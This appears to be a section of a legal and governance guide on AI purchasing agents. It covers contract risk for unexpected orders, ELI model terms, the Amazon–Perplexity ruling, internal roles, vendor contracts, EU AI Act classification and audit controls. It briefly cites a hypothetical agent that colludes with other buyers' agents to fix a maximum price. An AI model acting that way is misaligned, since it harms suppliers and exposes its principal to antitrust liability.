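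The same section can work against a company that uses an agent. If a person makes an error while dealing with the agent, such as typing EUR 15.50 instead of EUR 155, they may be able to undo the deal, and the contract cannot exclude this right. To use it, the person must report the error promptly and return anything received without having benefited from it. The right does not apply if the agent gave the person a chance to correct the error. The manufacturer's agent should therefore repeat the price and quantity back to a salesperson and wait for confirmation before it places an order.

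### Settling the risk by contract

A buyer and a regular supplier can decide in advance who bears the risk of an unexpected order. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains terms for this purpose, drafted with UNCITRAL. The European Law Institute (ELI) had not adopted the May 2026 draft, and the terms bind only companies that put them in a contract.

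The draft offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome", and they give different answers for the bearings.

| An action is unexpected if it is | The EUR 6,200 order |
|---|---|
| Outside the parameters or purposes stated in the contract | Expected, unless the contract states the EUR 1,000 limit |
| Not one the parties could reasonably expect | Probably expected, because the order looks normal |
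| Outside the parameters the user set in accordance with the contract | Possibly unexpected, although the supplier could not see the limit |

The third definition suits the buyer, and a careful supplier would probably reject it or insist on seeing the limits.

The draft also offers four options for handling an unexpected order. Under option A, the order does not bind the user of the system. Under option B, the user can object promptly, and both parties then review the action and may agree to set it aside. Options C and D require the user to give prompt notice that it does not want to be bound. Option C lets the user keep an unexpected order if it likes the result, which is generous to the buyer. Under option D, a user who fails to give notice in time remains bound, which seems fairer to a supplier that has to start production.

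A manufacturer that wants to keep its limit secret can instead agree that an order is binding only if it has a number issued by the manufacturer's ordering system, and have the system issue the number only after every check has passed. Article 7 of the Model Law also allows the parties to agree on this procedure. The procedure would not have helped with the faulty update if the same fault let the system issue the number.

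Such terms apply only between parties that have some existing relationship. IMDA and other authorities mainly advise the company that deploys the agent, but Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by who can make rules for the agents. One organisation may govern all of them, several may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. The ELI terms fit the second setting, where organisations share rules through a framework agreement between two companies or a marketplace's conditions. If the manufacturer's agent finds an unknown seller on the web, only general law applies.

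### Buying on another company's website

A marketplace may not want agents on its site. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser shops for its users, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, lifted an order that had barred the browser from Amazon's site. The judges regarded the browser's assistant as a tool and held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder*, 2026).

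Like the contract rules, the ruling treats the user as the one who acts, but it does not concern contracts. It depended on the user's own browser communicating with Amazon. Many procurement agents run on a vendor's servers and contact websites directly from there, and the court did not rule on such designs. It wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court found "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents. The decision concerned only a preliminary order, and the case continues.

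Amazon can still enforce its terms of service. In an earlier dispute over automated data collection, LinkedIn lost on the anti-hacking statute but won on breach of contract, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban. Before the manufacturer's agent buys gloves on a marketplace, somebody should check whether the marketplace allows agents.

### Dividing responsibility inside the company

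The supplier has a claim against the manufacturer, whichever department made the mistake. The rules of contract formation let a company decide how to divide responsibility among its departments. Singapore's voluntary framework warns that an agent's autonomy complicates duties that a company assigned for fixed workflows, and that involving many people can dilute accountability. The manufacturer could divide the work as follows.

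| Role | Responsible for | After the unapproved order |
|---|---|---|
| Budget holder (maintenance) | The need for the goods and the money to pay for them | Decides whether the plant can use the bearings |
| Procurement | The agent's authority, the buying rules and relations with suppliers | Accepts the order or objects the same day |
| IT | The agent's account, working checks and software changes | Finds out why the gate was off and restores it |
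| Finance | Total limits, payment and the accounts | Records the commitment and looks for other orders that escaped the gate |
| Internal audit | Independent tests of all these controls | Examines why nobody noticed and reports to the board |

Each duty needs a named person. The purchasing manager is responsible for the agent's authority, but it would be unfair to blame her for a software update that IT installed without telling her. IT should therefore get her consent before any change to the gate, then test the changed gate with an order above the limit before the agent resumes work.

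Internal audit should not design or operate the gate, because it would then be checking its own work. Finance should keep control of the cumulative limits, because if procurement could raise them on its own, the department that wants to buy would also control how much it may spend.

### The vendor and the model's developer

Article 7 of the Model Law covers only the relationship between buyer and supplier. UNCITRAL's guide leaves open any claim that the buyer may have against the agent's provider. That claim depends mostly on the contract between them, so the buyer has to secure its rights before it buys the agent.

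**Access to logs.** The guide lists operation logs and malfunction reports among the information that can make automated contracting more transparent, but acknowledges that a third-party provider may protect such information from disclosure. The contract should give the manufacturer the right to export all the data its audit trail needs, even after the contract ends. It should also require the vendor to preserve the logs as soon as the manufacturer reports an incident.

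**Notice of changes.** The vendor should give, say, 30 days' notice before it updates the model or changes the agent's instructions, tools or checks. An urgent security fix can't wait that long, so the contract could allow it with immediate notice and give the buyer a right to pause the agent without paying. In the bearings case, a duty to announce changes to the checks would have given IT a reason to test the gate.

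**Liability.** Software vendors often limit their liability to one year's fees. At EUR 2 per order, the manufacturer would pay EUR 20,000 a year for 10,000 orders. If a fault sent 300 wrong orders of nearly EUR 1,000 each in one morning, and the manufacturer lost 30% of their value, it could lose about EUR 90,000, and the limit would cover less than a quarter of that. The manufacturer can ask for a higher limit for failures of the spending checks, which the vendor controls, and accept the ordinary limit for poor choices of supplier. A vendor will probably resist paying for choices that depend on the customer's instructions.

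The contract with the vendor should match the promises the manufacturer makes to suppliers. Under the ELI draft, each party guarantees that its system's settings correspond to the contract. A manufacturer that accepts this term without a similar guarantee from its vendor bears the whole risk of a faulty setting.

The manufacturer usually deals with the model's developer only through the vendor. If the vendor rents the model, the manufacturer may have no contract with the developer. The manufacturer should ask the vendor which model it uses and require the vendor to pass on the developer's notices of changes and withdrawals. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether a developer could be liable for its agent under other legal theories, such as negligence.

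The buyer keeps some responsibility whatever the vendor promises. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that agrees with other buyers' agents on a maximum price to pay suppliers. The company using the agent could face an antitrust investigation and, separately, a dispute with its AI vendor over who should have prevented the agreement. Under Article 10 of the Model Law, using an automated system does not excuse breaking another law. A vendor's promise to reimburse the company may cover some of the cost but does not remove the violation.

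### Is supplier selection "high-risk" in the European Union?

The EU AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that can make a system high-risk, and choosing suppliers of goods is not among them. An agent that chooses a supplier of bearings is therefore not high-risk for that reason alone.

The answer can change when the supplier is a person, because point 4 of Annex III covers employment, the management of workers and access to self-employment. It includes systems intended for the "recruitment or selection of natural persons" and systems that evaluate people's performance in a working relationship.

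| What the agent chooses | Within point 4 of Annex III? |
|---|---|
| A company that sells bearings | No |
| A cleaning company that assigns its own staff | No, if the agent does not assess individual workers |
| A freelance welder for a two-month repair | Probably yes |
| Named workers offered by a staffing agency | Probably yes |
| A self-employed craftsman who sells finished parts | Unclear, because the purchase is for goods and not for work |

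A credit check on a self-employed supplier may also fall under Annex III, which lists systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons. The act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so an agent that scores freelancers on their past behaviour is unlikely to qualify.

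A company that uses a high-risk system must, among other things, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Annex III duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. A company that plans to use an agent to select freelancers should check the date in the current consolidated text of the act. The simplest precaution is to have people make those selections.

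Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, also requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The rule covers an agent that emails a supplier's salesperson, even for a routine purchase such as toner.

### Financial controls, records and audit

The unapproved order can be an enforceable contract and still be a control failure. US securities law requires companies with registered securities to keep accurate books and to have controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow "management's general or specific authorization". An order that skipped the approval gate had neither kind of authorisation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year, and for larger companies an outside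 auditor must give an opinion on those controls. These rules would apply to the manufacturer only if it had securities registered in the United States.

One order for EUR 6,200 would hardly matter in a large company's accounts. The auditor would be more concerned about how long the gate was off and how many of the 10,000 orders passed through it in that time. An order missing from the ledger is a particular problem at year-end, because the company may have received the goods without recording what it owes. Finance can look for these cases by comparing the ordering system's list with supplier confirmations and warehouse receipts.

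Other laws determine how long a company must keep its purchasing records. In US states with the uniform act, an electronic copy generally satisfies such a law if it accurately reflects the original information and remains accessible. According to the act's comments, a company may change its computer systems during the five to ten years it must keep many records. A log that only the vendor's software can open may become useless when the contract ends.

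The act also prevents a court from rejecting a record solely because it is electronic, but the company still has to show that the record is authentic. A supplier can use any evidence to prove that an order came from the manufacturer, including the strength of the security procedure behind it. A signed token from the agent's own account would be good evidence for the supplier, and the lack of one would help the manufacturer show that an order came from somebody else.

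Guidance from audit bodies is voluntary and mostly general. The Institute of Internal Auditors updated its AI auditing framework in 2024. The framework separates the board's oversight, management's responsibility for the controls and internal audit's independent review, and the manufacturer needs the same separation for its agent. Also in 2024, staff of the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, published a summary of talks with audit firms and companies about generative AI. The firms generally held employees responsible for work done with these tools and expected it to be supervised as closely as other work. Neither document sets an approval threshold for purchases or an acceptable error rate, so the manufacturer has to set its own and be able to defend them to its auditor.
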